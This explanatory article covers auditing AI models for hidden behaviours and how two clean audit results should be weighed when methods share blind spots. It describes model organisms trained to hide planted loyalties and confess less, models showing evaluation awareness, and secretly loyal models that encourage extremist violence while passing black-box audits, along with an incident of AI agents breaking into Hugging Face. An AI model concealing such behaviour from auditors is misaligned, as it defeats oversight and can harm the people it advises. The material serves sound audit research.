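# Combining AI audit methods: what two clean results are worth when the methods can fail together

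## What an audit method does and what a clean result means

An AI audit examines an AI model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as lying to users or working towards a goal that the developer never intended. An audit method is one procedure within the audit. It looks for a stated problem and returns either a finding or a clean result, which means that it reported nothing. No single method finds everything, so auditors often pair one that studies what the model writes with one that studies the numbers inside it.

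Suppose a company has trained a language model to advise government clients, and during training the model became loyal to one foreign state. It slants its advice when that state's interests are at stake and otherwise behaves normally. When asked directly, it answers that it has no loyalties. One auditor runs several hundred test conversations and sees nothing odd. A colleague has trained a detector to recognise deceptive answers from the model's internal signals, and it flags nothing either. The person who decides on the release now has two clean results for a model that has the problem, and needs to know how often each method gives a clean result on models like this one and whether the two methods tend to fail on the same models.

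Researchers deliberately train some models to have a known problem, so that they can count how often an audit misses it. These are called model organisms. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalty. For most of their experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights Meta has published, to play a fictitious assistant. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations that display it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. At that stage the models often confessed when asked. The team therefore collected the prompts that drew confessions, had another language model rewrite the answers to remove whatever gave the behaviour away, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The models then confessed far less often but still showed the behaviour.

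### How the two kinds of method work

A behavioural, or black-box, test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In the simplest version, an auditor writes prompts and reads the answers. Language models now do much of this work. Petri, an automated auditing tool, expands short seed instructions into conversations of many turns with the model under test. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 seeds against each of their models and kept the 50 transcripts with the highest scores for concerning and bizarre content. The scores come from a judge, another language model that marks a transcript against a description of what to look for. To check how strongly a planted behaviour showed, the AuditBench team had a judge mark a model's responses to 50 scenarios from 0 to 10, and counted 5 or more as showing the behaviour. Other techniques don't rely on ordinary conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes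 the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which can bring out material that it was trained to withhold.

An investigator agent is a language model that uses such tools to question another model and plans its own investigation. The one in AuditBench runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has produced 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), then must name ten candidate behaviours. The run succeeds if any of the ten matches the planted one. This rule is generous, because in a real audit nobody has a known answer to check the ten guesses against.

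An internal reading, or white-box method, reads or alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The simplest such method is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether the model believes a statement is false. To build one, an auditor collects texts of two labelled kinds, for example honest and dishonest answers, runs them through the model, and records the list of activations *h* at a chosen layer. The auditor then fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for one kind and low for the other. On new text, a score above a threshold chosen by the auditor counts as a finding. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives.

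A probe can only detect the property for which its builder had labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, many of which people can name. Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor takes the difference between the activations for an honest prompt and a dishonest one, adds it to the model's activations while the model is answering, and compares the steered answer with the normal one. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary sentences. A list of features or a page of descriptions only becomes a finding when a person or an investigator agent recognises the hidden loyalty in it.

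Auditors can also examine a model's chain of thought and its training data. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought may contain a plan that the answer conceals. The training data can show where a problem came from, or that an outsider planted it. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets have found hateful and abusive material that earlier users had overlooked.

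### Counting misses

Researchers can use model organisms to measure how well an audit method works. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each examine 100 models with the same kind of planted problem. The counts in this example are invented.

| 100 models with the problem | Probe: finding | Probe: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural test: finding** | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| **Behavioural test: clean** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
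| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A method's miss rate is the share of models with the problem that it passes as clean. In the table, this is 20 per cent for the behavioural test and 30 per cent for the probe. The joint miss rate, the share that both methods pass as clean, is 12 per cent. If the two methods' misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be about 6 per cent, because 30 per cent of 20 per cent is 6 per cent. The actual rate is twice that. Correlated failure means a joint miss rate higher than the product of the two miss rates.

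Correlated failure usually has a cause. A condition that makes both methods miss the same problem is called a shared blind spot. Suppose the disloyal adviser slants its answers only when a client mentions one treaty, and no test conversation mentions that treaty. The judge has no slanted answer to mark, and the probe, which runs on the same conversations, has no deceptive activations to detect.

A method that flagged every model would have a miss rate of zero but be useless, so the miss rate has to be considered alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of models without the problem that the method flags. Suppose the behavioural test flags 5 of 100 sound models and the probe flags 10. A company that holds back any model with at least one finding would then hold back between 10 and 15 sound ones, depending on how many of the false alarms overlap. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate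 set of models that don't have the problem. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so on their own they can only be used to measure miss rates.

### Why "nothing found" differs from "nothing there"

A behavioural test can prove that a problem exists by producing it, but it cannot prove that there is no problem. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Even a test that uses the right kind of scenario can miss a problem by chance. A model that misbehaves in one such scenario out of a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through 50 of them without misbehaving (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Running more scenarios quickly reduces this risk, but it does not help to find a problem that none of the scenarios test for.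 Petri's default seeds, for example, largely set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so a clean result from them is little evidence that a model does not flatter users.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Its good behavior in the test can then be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates it had measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even without this effect, it is hard to generalize from tests to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings in which the test took place.

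Internal readings can in principle do better than behavioural tests at showing that a model lacks a behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the habit of pandering to the user's views. A behavioural tester can only collect examples in which the model did not pander. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to pander to. But an auditor will have tried only one or a few classifiers, and one that finds nothing may have used the wrong layer or the wrong training examples. Casper and colleagues also call the methods imperfect and describe a thorough understanding of a large model's computations as an open challenge.

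Sometimes an audit falls short because the auditors have incomplete material, rather than because of their method. In the summer of 2026, staff from Redwood and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, went to OpenAI to investigate a break-in. Agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators had planned two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A clean result after the first visit would have applied only to the transcripts they had at that point.

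### What access each method needs, and who gets it

For most behavioural tests, an auditor only has to send inputs and read outputs, although prefilling also requires an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's answer. Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles require access to the model's activations, and steering requires permission to change them. To check the model's written reasoning, an auditor needs the unedited text. Examining the training data requires separate access, because the data is not part of the model.

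In 2024, Casper and colleagues sorted auditors' access into levels. Black-box access covers queries and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights and the right to train it further. They also described outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. They argued that input-output access alone is too little for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. At the time, as far as the public record showed, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had little more than black-box access.

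Developers object that deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run white-box procedures through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Their case is about what deeper access makes possible, but auditors may not get better results with it in practice. The AuditBench agent did best with black-box tools.

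*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts reading activations as grey-box access, while the table of techniques in Casper and colleagues lists interpretability work only under white-box access or its remote equivalent. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" in an audit report whether anyone could have run a probe.

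By January 2026, the usual terms of access for outside evaluators had improved only a little. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who often have black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, and get days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. Some reviews of company risk had more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a good deal of non-public information.

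The larger change came on 15 October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, and let them publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrower reviews and need the company's consent to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture even from METR. The missing architecture details could matter for internal readings, because building a probe requires choosing a layer.

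OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

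For a reader of two clean results, who did which work matters as much as how much access the auditors had in total. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, analyses models during training runs, primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control. A behavioural result and an internal reading of the same model may therefore come from different organisations, on different terms, and possibly from different checkpoints. Outsiders without a contract are mostly limited to black-box tests, except on models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose makers publish enough for independent evaluation, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes. Apollo's agreement, which it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), directly helps its readers by allowing it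 to explain the conditions and limitations of its work in public.

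## Calculating what two clean results are worth

A clean result should lower the estimated chance that a model has the problem, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the drop. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that the problem is present divided by the chance that it is absent. For two clean results it takes this form:

odds after = odds before × P(both clean, given a problem) ÷ P(both clean, given no problem)

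P stands for probability. The odds before the audit, which statisticians call the prior, reflect what the auditors believed before running either method. The first probability on the right-hand side is the joint miss rate, and the second is the share of sound models that neither method flags. All of these quantities must refer to the same problem, so an auditor can't combine a miss rate for flattery with a prior for disloyalty.

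### A worked example

Suppose the auditors, before any testing, put the chance that the government adviser has a hidden loyalty at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. As in the invented counts above, the probe misses 30 per cent of such problems and the behavioural test misses 20 per cent. Assume for now that neither method raises false alarms, so every sound model passes both and the last term in the formula is 1.

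The probe runs first and finds nothing, so the odds fall to 1/9 × 0.3 = 0.033, a probability of 3.2 per cent (0.033 ÷ 1.033). The behavioural test then finds nothing. If the two methods miss independently, their joint miss rate is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent, so the odds after both results are 1/9 × 0.06 = 0.0067, a probability of 0.66 per cent.

An auditor can get the same figure by applying the rule twice, first with 0.3 and then with 0.2, but the second step is only right if the misses are independent. The 0.2 is the behavioural test's miss rate among all models with the problem. After the probe has passed a model, the second step needs the test's miss rate among models whose problem the probe missed. In the invented counts, the test misses 12 of those 30 models, or 40 per cent. Using 0.4 in the second step leaves a probability of 1.3 per cent, about twice the figure under independence.

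Statisticians often express the overlap as a correlation coefficient, phi (φ), which is zero when the misses are independent and positive when they coincide more often than chance predicts. If *m₁* and *m₂* are the two miss rates, then:

joint miss rate = *m₁m₂* + φ × √(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

For miss rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the square root is 0.183. A phi of 0.5 therefore adds about 9.2 percentage points to the 6 per cent, giving a joint miss rate of 15.2 per cent and a remaining probability of 1.7 per cent. If the probe misses everything that the behavioural test misses, the joint miss rate is 20 per cent and the remaining probability is 2.2 per cent. The probe then adds nothing, because the behavioural test alone would also leave 2.2 per cent.

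In this example the overlap changes the answer by a factor of about three, but the prior can matter more. Auditors who started at 50 per cent would end up at 5.7 per cent if the misses were independent and at 17 per cent if they overlapped completely. The audit can't supply the prior, but readers who disagree with the auditors' prior can multiply their own prior odds by the same joint miss rate.

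### Adding false alarms

In the earlier example, the behavioural test flagged 5 per cent of sound models and the probe flagged 10 per cent. If these false alarms are independent, 85.5 per cent of sound models pass both (0.95 × 0.90). Two clean results are then slightly less reassuring than if every sound model passed both, because the joint miss rate is divided by 0.855 rather than 1.

| How the misses overlap | Joint miss rate | Chance of a problem, no false alarms | Chance of a problem, with false alarms |
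|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 0.66% | 0.77% |
| As in the invented counts | 12% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| φ = 0.5 | 15.2% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Complete overlap | 20% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

False alarms make little difference here because both methods rarely raise them, but a high false alarm rate can make a clean result uninformative. Suppose a probe misses 20 per cent of problems and flags 80 per cent of sound models. It returns a clean result for one model in five whether or not the problem is there, so that result is no evidence that the model is sound. A clean result is reassuring only if the method passes sound models more often than it passes models with the problem.

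With complete overlap, a second clean result can even count slightly against the model. A clean result from the behavioural test alone, which has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, leaves a 2.3 per cent probability that the model has a problem. A clean result from the probe raises this to 2.5 per cent, because the probe passes every flawed model that the behavioural test missed but only 90 per cent of sound models. The effect is small, and real methods will seldom overlap completely, but an auditor who knows only that both methods are fairly good can't assume that the second clean result helped.

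### How far misses can overlap

The two miss rates on their own do not determine the joint miss rate, but they limit it. Two methods can't both miss more models than the better one misses alone. And if the two miss rates add up to more than 100 per cent, some misses have to coincide. The limits are:

the larger of 0 and *m₁* + *m₂* − 1 ≤ joint miss rate ≤ the smaller of *m₁* and *m₂*

If two methods have miss rates of 30 and 20 per cent, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. The lower limit matters for weak methods. If one method misses 70 of 100 models and the other misses 60 of the same 100, they must have at least 30 misses in common, however different the methods are.

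The miss rates also limit phi, which can only range from −0.33 to 0.76 when they are 30 and 20 per cent. Phi stays below 1 even with complete overlap because, of every hundred models, the probe still misses ten that the behavioural test catches. A reported phi of 0.5 is therefore about two-thirds of the way from independence to the worst case, and reading it as half-way would be too optimistic.

Misses can also overlap less than they would by chance, which is what auditors hope for when they pair very different methods. Suppose hidden loyalties come in two equally common kinds. The probe misses 50 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, while the behavioural test misses 5 per cent of the first and 35 per cent of the second. The overall miss rates are still 30 and 20 per cent. But only 2.5 per cent of the first kind and 3.5 per cent of the second get past both methods, so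 the joint miss rate is 3 per cent, half of what it would be if the misses were independent. Two clean results would then leave a 0.33 per cent probability of a hidden loyalty.

### Why separately built methods miss the same problems

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes a majority vote. The technique was expensive, but people are experimenting with it again because language models have made code cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Early supporters of N-version programming expected that teams working separately would write programs that failed independently.

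Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined all the programmers who might have written the program, and defined an input's difficulty as the share of those programmers whose program would get it wrong. If two programs come at random from this population, they fail independently on any one input, but across all inputs they do so only if every input is equally difficult.

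Their illustration uses two coins, each with a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25 per cent of trials. The true figure is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², or 26 per cent. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on the first makes it more likely that the 60 per cent condition applies, and so that the second will land tails too.

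Larger differences in difficulty have a much larger effect. Suppose that 80 per cent of the problems an audit might face are easy, and that each of two methods misses an easy problem 10 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are hard, and each method misses a hard problem 90 per cent of the time. Each method's overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 per cent. If the methods failed independently, both would miss 6.8 per cent of problems, but here they both miss 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 17 per cent.

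This is because hard problems make up only a fifth of the total but 69 per cent of those that the first method misses. The second method therefore misses 65 per cent of the problems that the first method missed. With a 10 per cent prior probability of a problem and no false alarms, two clean results leave a 1.9 per cent probability that a problem exists. If the methods were independent, that probability would be 0.75 per cent.

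Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write with different methodologies, so that an input which is difficult for one may be easy for the other. The same mathematics works for two audit methods. Let *pᵢ* be the share of problems that are of kind *i*, and let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the chances that methods A and B miss a problem of that kind. The overall miss rates are the averages:

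*ā* = Σ *pᵢaᵢ* and *b̄* = Σ *pᵢbᵢ*

If the methods miss independently within each kind, the chance that both miss a problem of kind *i* is *aᵢbᵢ*, and the joint miss rate is Σ *pᵢaᵢbᵢ*. The covariance measures whether the two methods find the same kinds difficult. It is the average product of their distances from their own means:

Cov(*a*, *b*) = Σ *pᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) = Σ *pᵢaᵢbᵢ* − *āb̄*

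Moving the last term to the other side gives the result:

joint miss rate = *āb̄* + Cov(*a*, *b*)

In the example with easy and hard problems, each method's miss rate is 16 points below its average on the easy ones and 64 points above it on the hard ones. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.16² + 0.2 × 0.64² = 0.102. Adding this to the product of the two average miss rates, 0.068, gives the 17 per cent chance that both methods miss. For the two kinds of loyalty, the covariance is negative (−0.03) because each method does worse than usual where the other does better.

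Low miss rates do not make two methods independent. According to Eckhardt and Lee, the departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, even if the average is low. In one of their examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if failures were independent, but 17 with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable to expect. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty and chose that spread themselves. The lack of data remains the model's main weakness as a practical tool, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual because its parameters are so hard to estimate.

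The formula also assumes that, for a given problem, misses by the two methods are independent. This assumption fails if both methods use the same test conversations. In the earlier treaty example, suppose that half of all possible sets of test conversations mention the treaty, and that each method catches the problem only when its set does. If the probe and the behavioural test each use their own set, both miss the problem a quarter of the time. If they share one set, both miss it half the time. This overlap within each kind of problem adds to the covariance between kinds.

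### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson ran the first large test of independence in N-version programming in the mid-1980s, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

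Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

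About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed because of it, the first failed too.

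Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, who supported N-version programming, objected that the experiment's programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language, and only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

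In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

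On the narrow question of independence, Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, since their critics offered no measurement of coincident failures. A later experiment also supported them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes how NASA and four universities produced 20 programs. The team, which included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, rejected independence. The critics' doubts about scale are harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson's programs were written by students and were a few hundred lines long, and the two said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs.

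Their experiment still showed a benefit from diversity. The average program failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 0.004 per cent, an improvement of roughly 18 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001 per cent. Designers who relied on independence would have been right to add programs, but they would have badly overestimated how safe the result was.

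For audits, the most instructive finding is that unrelated faults can cause coincident failures. A probe may miss a loyalty because its training examples contained nothing similar, and a behavioural test may miss the same loyalty because its scenarios never involved the relevant country. The model then passes both. Auditors therefore can't show that their methods fail independently just by showing that the methods work differently.

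In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that software versions fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the arguments for the assumption are too weak to make it an axiom. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that assessors have to find out how dependent the versions actually are, which is hard. Auditors have an easier task in one respect, because miss rates of 20 or 30 per cent show up in far smaller samples than failure rates of one in a billion.

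### From writing programs to finding faults

Auditing is more like checking a program than writing one. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the difficulty model to methods that look for faults in a single program. Each fault has its own chance of escaping each method, and the joint miss rate is again the product of the methods' average miss rates plus the covariance.

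They illustrated it with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each of two simulated signalling programs, choosing from faults they had seen at real contractors. They trained computer science students either to check the code by reading it or to test how the program behaved. After exclusions, the data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. Littlewood and colleagues used the share of checkers and the share of testers who missed each fault to calculate what various pairs would miss.

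| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Checker and tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Checker and tester, from the model | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| Two checkers, from the model | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers, from the model | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |

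In Program 2, checking and testing complemented each other. One fault escaped 94 per cent of testers but only 15 per cent of checkers, and another escaped 81 per cent of checkers but only 28 per cent of testers. The covariance was negative, so a checker and a tester together would miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive. Each program had only eight faults, so one or two different faults could have changed the sign. The joint figures were also calculated from the model, because nobody counted the faults that a real checker and tester both missed. The experiment therefore shows that negative covariance can arise with realistic faults, but not how often auditors should expect it.

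The result for running one method twice is firmer because it follows from the mathematics. In that case *a* and *b* are the same, so the covariance becomes the variance of the problems' difficulty for that method. A variance is never negative, so two runs always miss at least as much as independence predicts, and they miss more whenever some problems are harder for the method than others. In the pooled railway data, two independent checkers would have missed 18 per cent of the faults, while the model gives 24.4 per cent.

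Further runs can quickly become less useful. For the method that misses 10 per cent of easy problems and 90 per cent of hard ones, a second run cuts the share missed from 26 to 17 per cent, and a third cuts it only to 15 per cent. After ten runs it is still 7 per cent, slightly more than the 6.8 per cent expected after two independent runs, because nearly all the problems the method still misses are hard. Ten clean runs of the same behavioural test can therefore be worth much less than they seem.

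Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two runs of A would miss the same share as two runs of B, one run of each misses less than either pair, unless the two methods have identical difficulties. This holds even if the covariance is positive. With more than two methods, and under similar conditions on how they compare, spreading the runs as evenly as possible is best.

The condition matters because a different method may still be too weak to be worth including. To show this, the paper sorts the railway faults into two classes. Checkers missed 70 per cent of the faults involving train routes over sections of track and 33 per cent of the rest. Testers missed 29 and 55 per cent respectively. If a new program had equal numbers of both classes, a checker and a tester would together miss 19.4 per cent and two testers 19.2 per cent, even though the covariance between checkers and testers is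 negative. The comparison makes the two testers look better than they are, because the calculation ignores differences in difficulty within each class. In the original data, the same simplification gave 20.7 per cent for two checkers, while the full calculation gave 24.4.

For the mixed pair, the shortcut gave 18.8 per cent and the full calculation 18.9. Within each class, how hard a fault was for checkers was unrelated to how hard it was for testers, so the average miss rates for the two classes were enough to predict the joint miss rate. Littlewood and colleagues found this surprising and treated it as luck. If auditors could find classes of hidden behaviour with the same property, they could estimate a pair's joint miss rate from separate studies of each method. They would also need to know how common each class is in the models they audit, which may be very different from its share in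 a set of model organisms.

Problems also differ in how much harm they do, and a method that finds many small faults may miss the serious ones. The same formulas work if the weights *pᵢ* stand for each problem's share of the expected harm. Two methods that overlap little by number of problems may overlap a great deal once the problems are weighted by harm.

### Problems that neither method can find

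Auditors who don't know the covariance can sometimes still calculate an upper limit on the joint miss rate. *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that the average probability of two separately written programs failing together is at most the average probability of one failing, multiplied by the probability that a programmer makes the most likely mistake. The argument also applies to audit methods that miss independently within each kind of problem. If the probe misses no kind more than 60 per cent of the time, it catches at least 40 per cent of whatever the behavioural test misses. With a behavioural miss rate of 20 per cent, the joint miss rate is at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent.

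This ceiling is only useful if the probe has some chance of catching every kind of problem. If it always misses one kind, the 60 per cent becomes 100 per cent, and the ceiling rises to the behavioural test's own miss rate. If the behavioural test always misses that kind too, the two methods share a blind spot, and the joint miss rate is at least the share of problems that fall in it.

Reliability engineers have long allowed for such shared causes of failure. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. Suppose that in 10 per cent of emergencies the conditions prevent any pump of that type from starting, and that otherwise the pumps always start. The two-pump system then fails as often as a single pump would. Engineers measure this risk with a beta factor, the chance that when one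 component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. In the limited hardware data that Littlewood cites, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. These figures are for machinery, so auditors have no reason to adopt them.

The same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose that 10 per cent of possible loyalties are invisible to both methods. The probe's miss rate of 30 per cent then consists of these 10 points and 20 more from loyalties that it could have caught. The behavioural test's 20 per cent consists of the same 10 points and 10 more. If the misses among the visible loyalties are independent, the joint miss rate is:

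0.10 + 0.90 × (0.20 ÷ 0.90) × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 12.2 per cent

This is almost the same as the 12 per cent in the invented counts, so a modest shared blind spot is enough to double the joint miss rate. If the prior probability of a problem is 10 per cent and neither method raises false alarms, two clean results reduce it to 1.3 per cent.

The auditors could improve both methods on the visible loyalties by running more conversations and giving the probe better training examples. Even if they eliminated every visible miss, each method's miss rate and the joint miss rate would fall only to 10 per cent, and the remaining probability would be 1.1 per cent. An auditor who multiplied the two methods' new miss rates would get a joint miss rate of 1 per cent and a remaining probability of 0.11 per cent, a tenth of the correct figure.

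Littlewood raises a similar doubt about the beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause. Engineers usually treat it as constant, but he notes that it may rise as components improve and that there is little hard evidence either way. In the example, the invisible loyalties account for half of the behavioural test's misses before the improvements and all of them afterwards. Assuming independence becomes more misleading as the methods get better, unless the improvements also help them catch the problems that both miss.

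## How each kind of method misses problems

Two methods tend to fail together when the same kinds of problem are hard for both to detect. An auditor judging a pair therefore has to write down when each method passes a bad model.

### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test passes a bad model if no test conversation triggers the problem, if the model conceals it, or if the judge can't tell the bad output from ordinary output. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger found that how often these tests miss a problem depends heavily on what the tester already knows.

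Their models resemble the disloyal government adviser. They trained three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to be secretly loyal to one politician, whom they call A. The versions have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When a user with extreme views wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encourages the user, even towards violence or sabotage. With everyone else it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

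The training set contained about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the assistant encourages an extremist who supports A. In the rest, it refuses because the user isn't an extremist or supports somebody else. These refusals taught the models to limit the behaviour to extremists who support A. In new conversations that met both conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. When one condition was missing, they showed it at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

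Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques. They asked each model directly about its loyalty, prefilled the start of its answer, and prefilled a scratchpad in which it would seem to be planning in private. In the fourth technique, they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about its secret loyalty. In the fifth, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They ran ten prompts per technique three times each, so every model gave 150 answers at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, after manual checking.

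| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | What sets this loyalty off, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not what sets the loyalty off | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

At the first three levels, no technique found anything in any model. At level 3, the auditor even knew what kind of user to imitate, but not which politician that user should support.

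The results at level 4 probably overstate what a real auditor would achieve. A language model given a full description of the loyalty marked the answers first, but the manual check confirmed only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged across the whole study. Models often invent hidden loyalties when an auditor asks leading questions, and an auditor who didn't know the real loyalty would have to work out which confessions were real.

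Petri, the automated auditing tool, did no better when Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times for each model at each level. At the first three levels, its judges gave the disloyal models about the same scores as untrained ones, and a manual check confirmed that the loyalty never appeared. At level 5, Petri posed as an angry supporter of A who was ready to act, and the loyalty appeared in 8 of 20 conversations with the 1.5B model, 10 with the 7B model and 8 with the 32B model.

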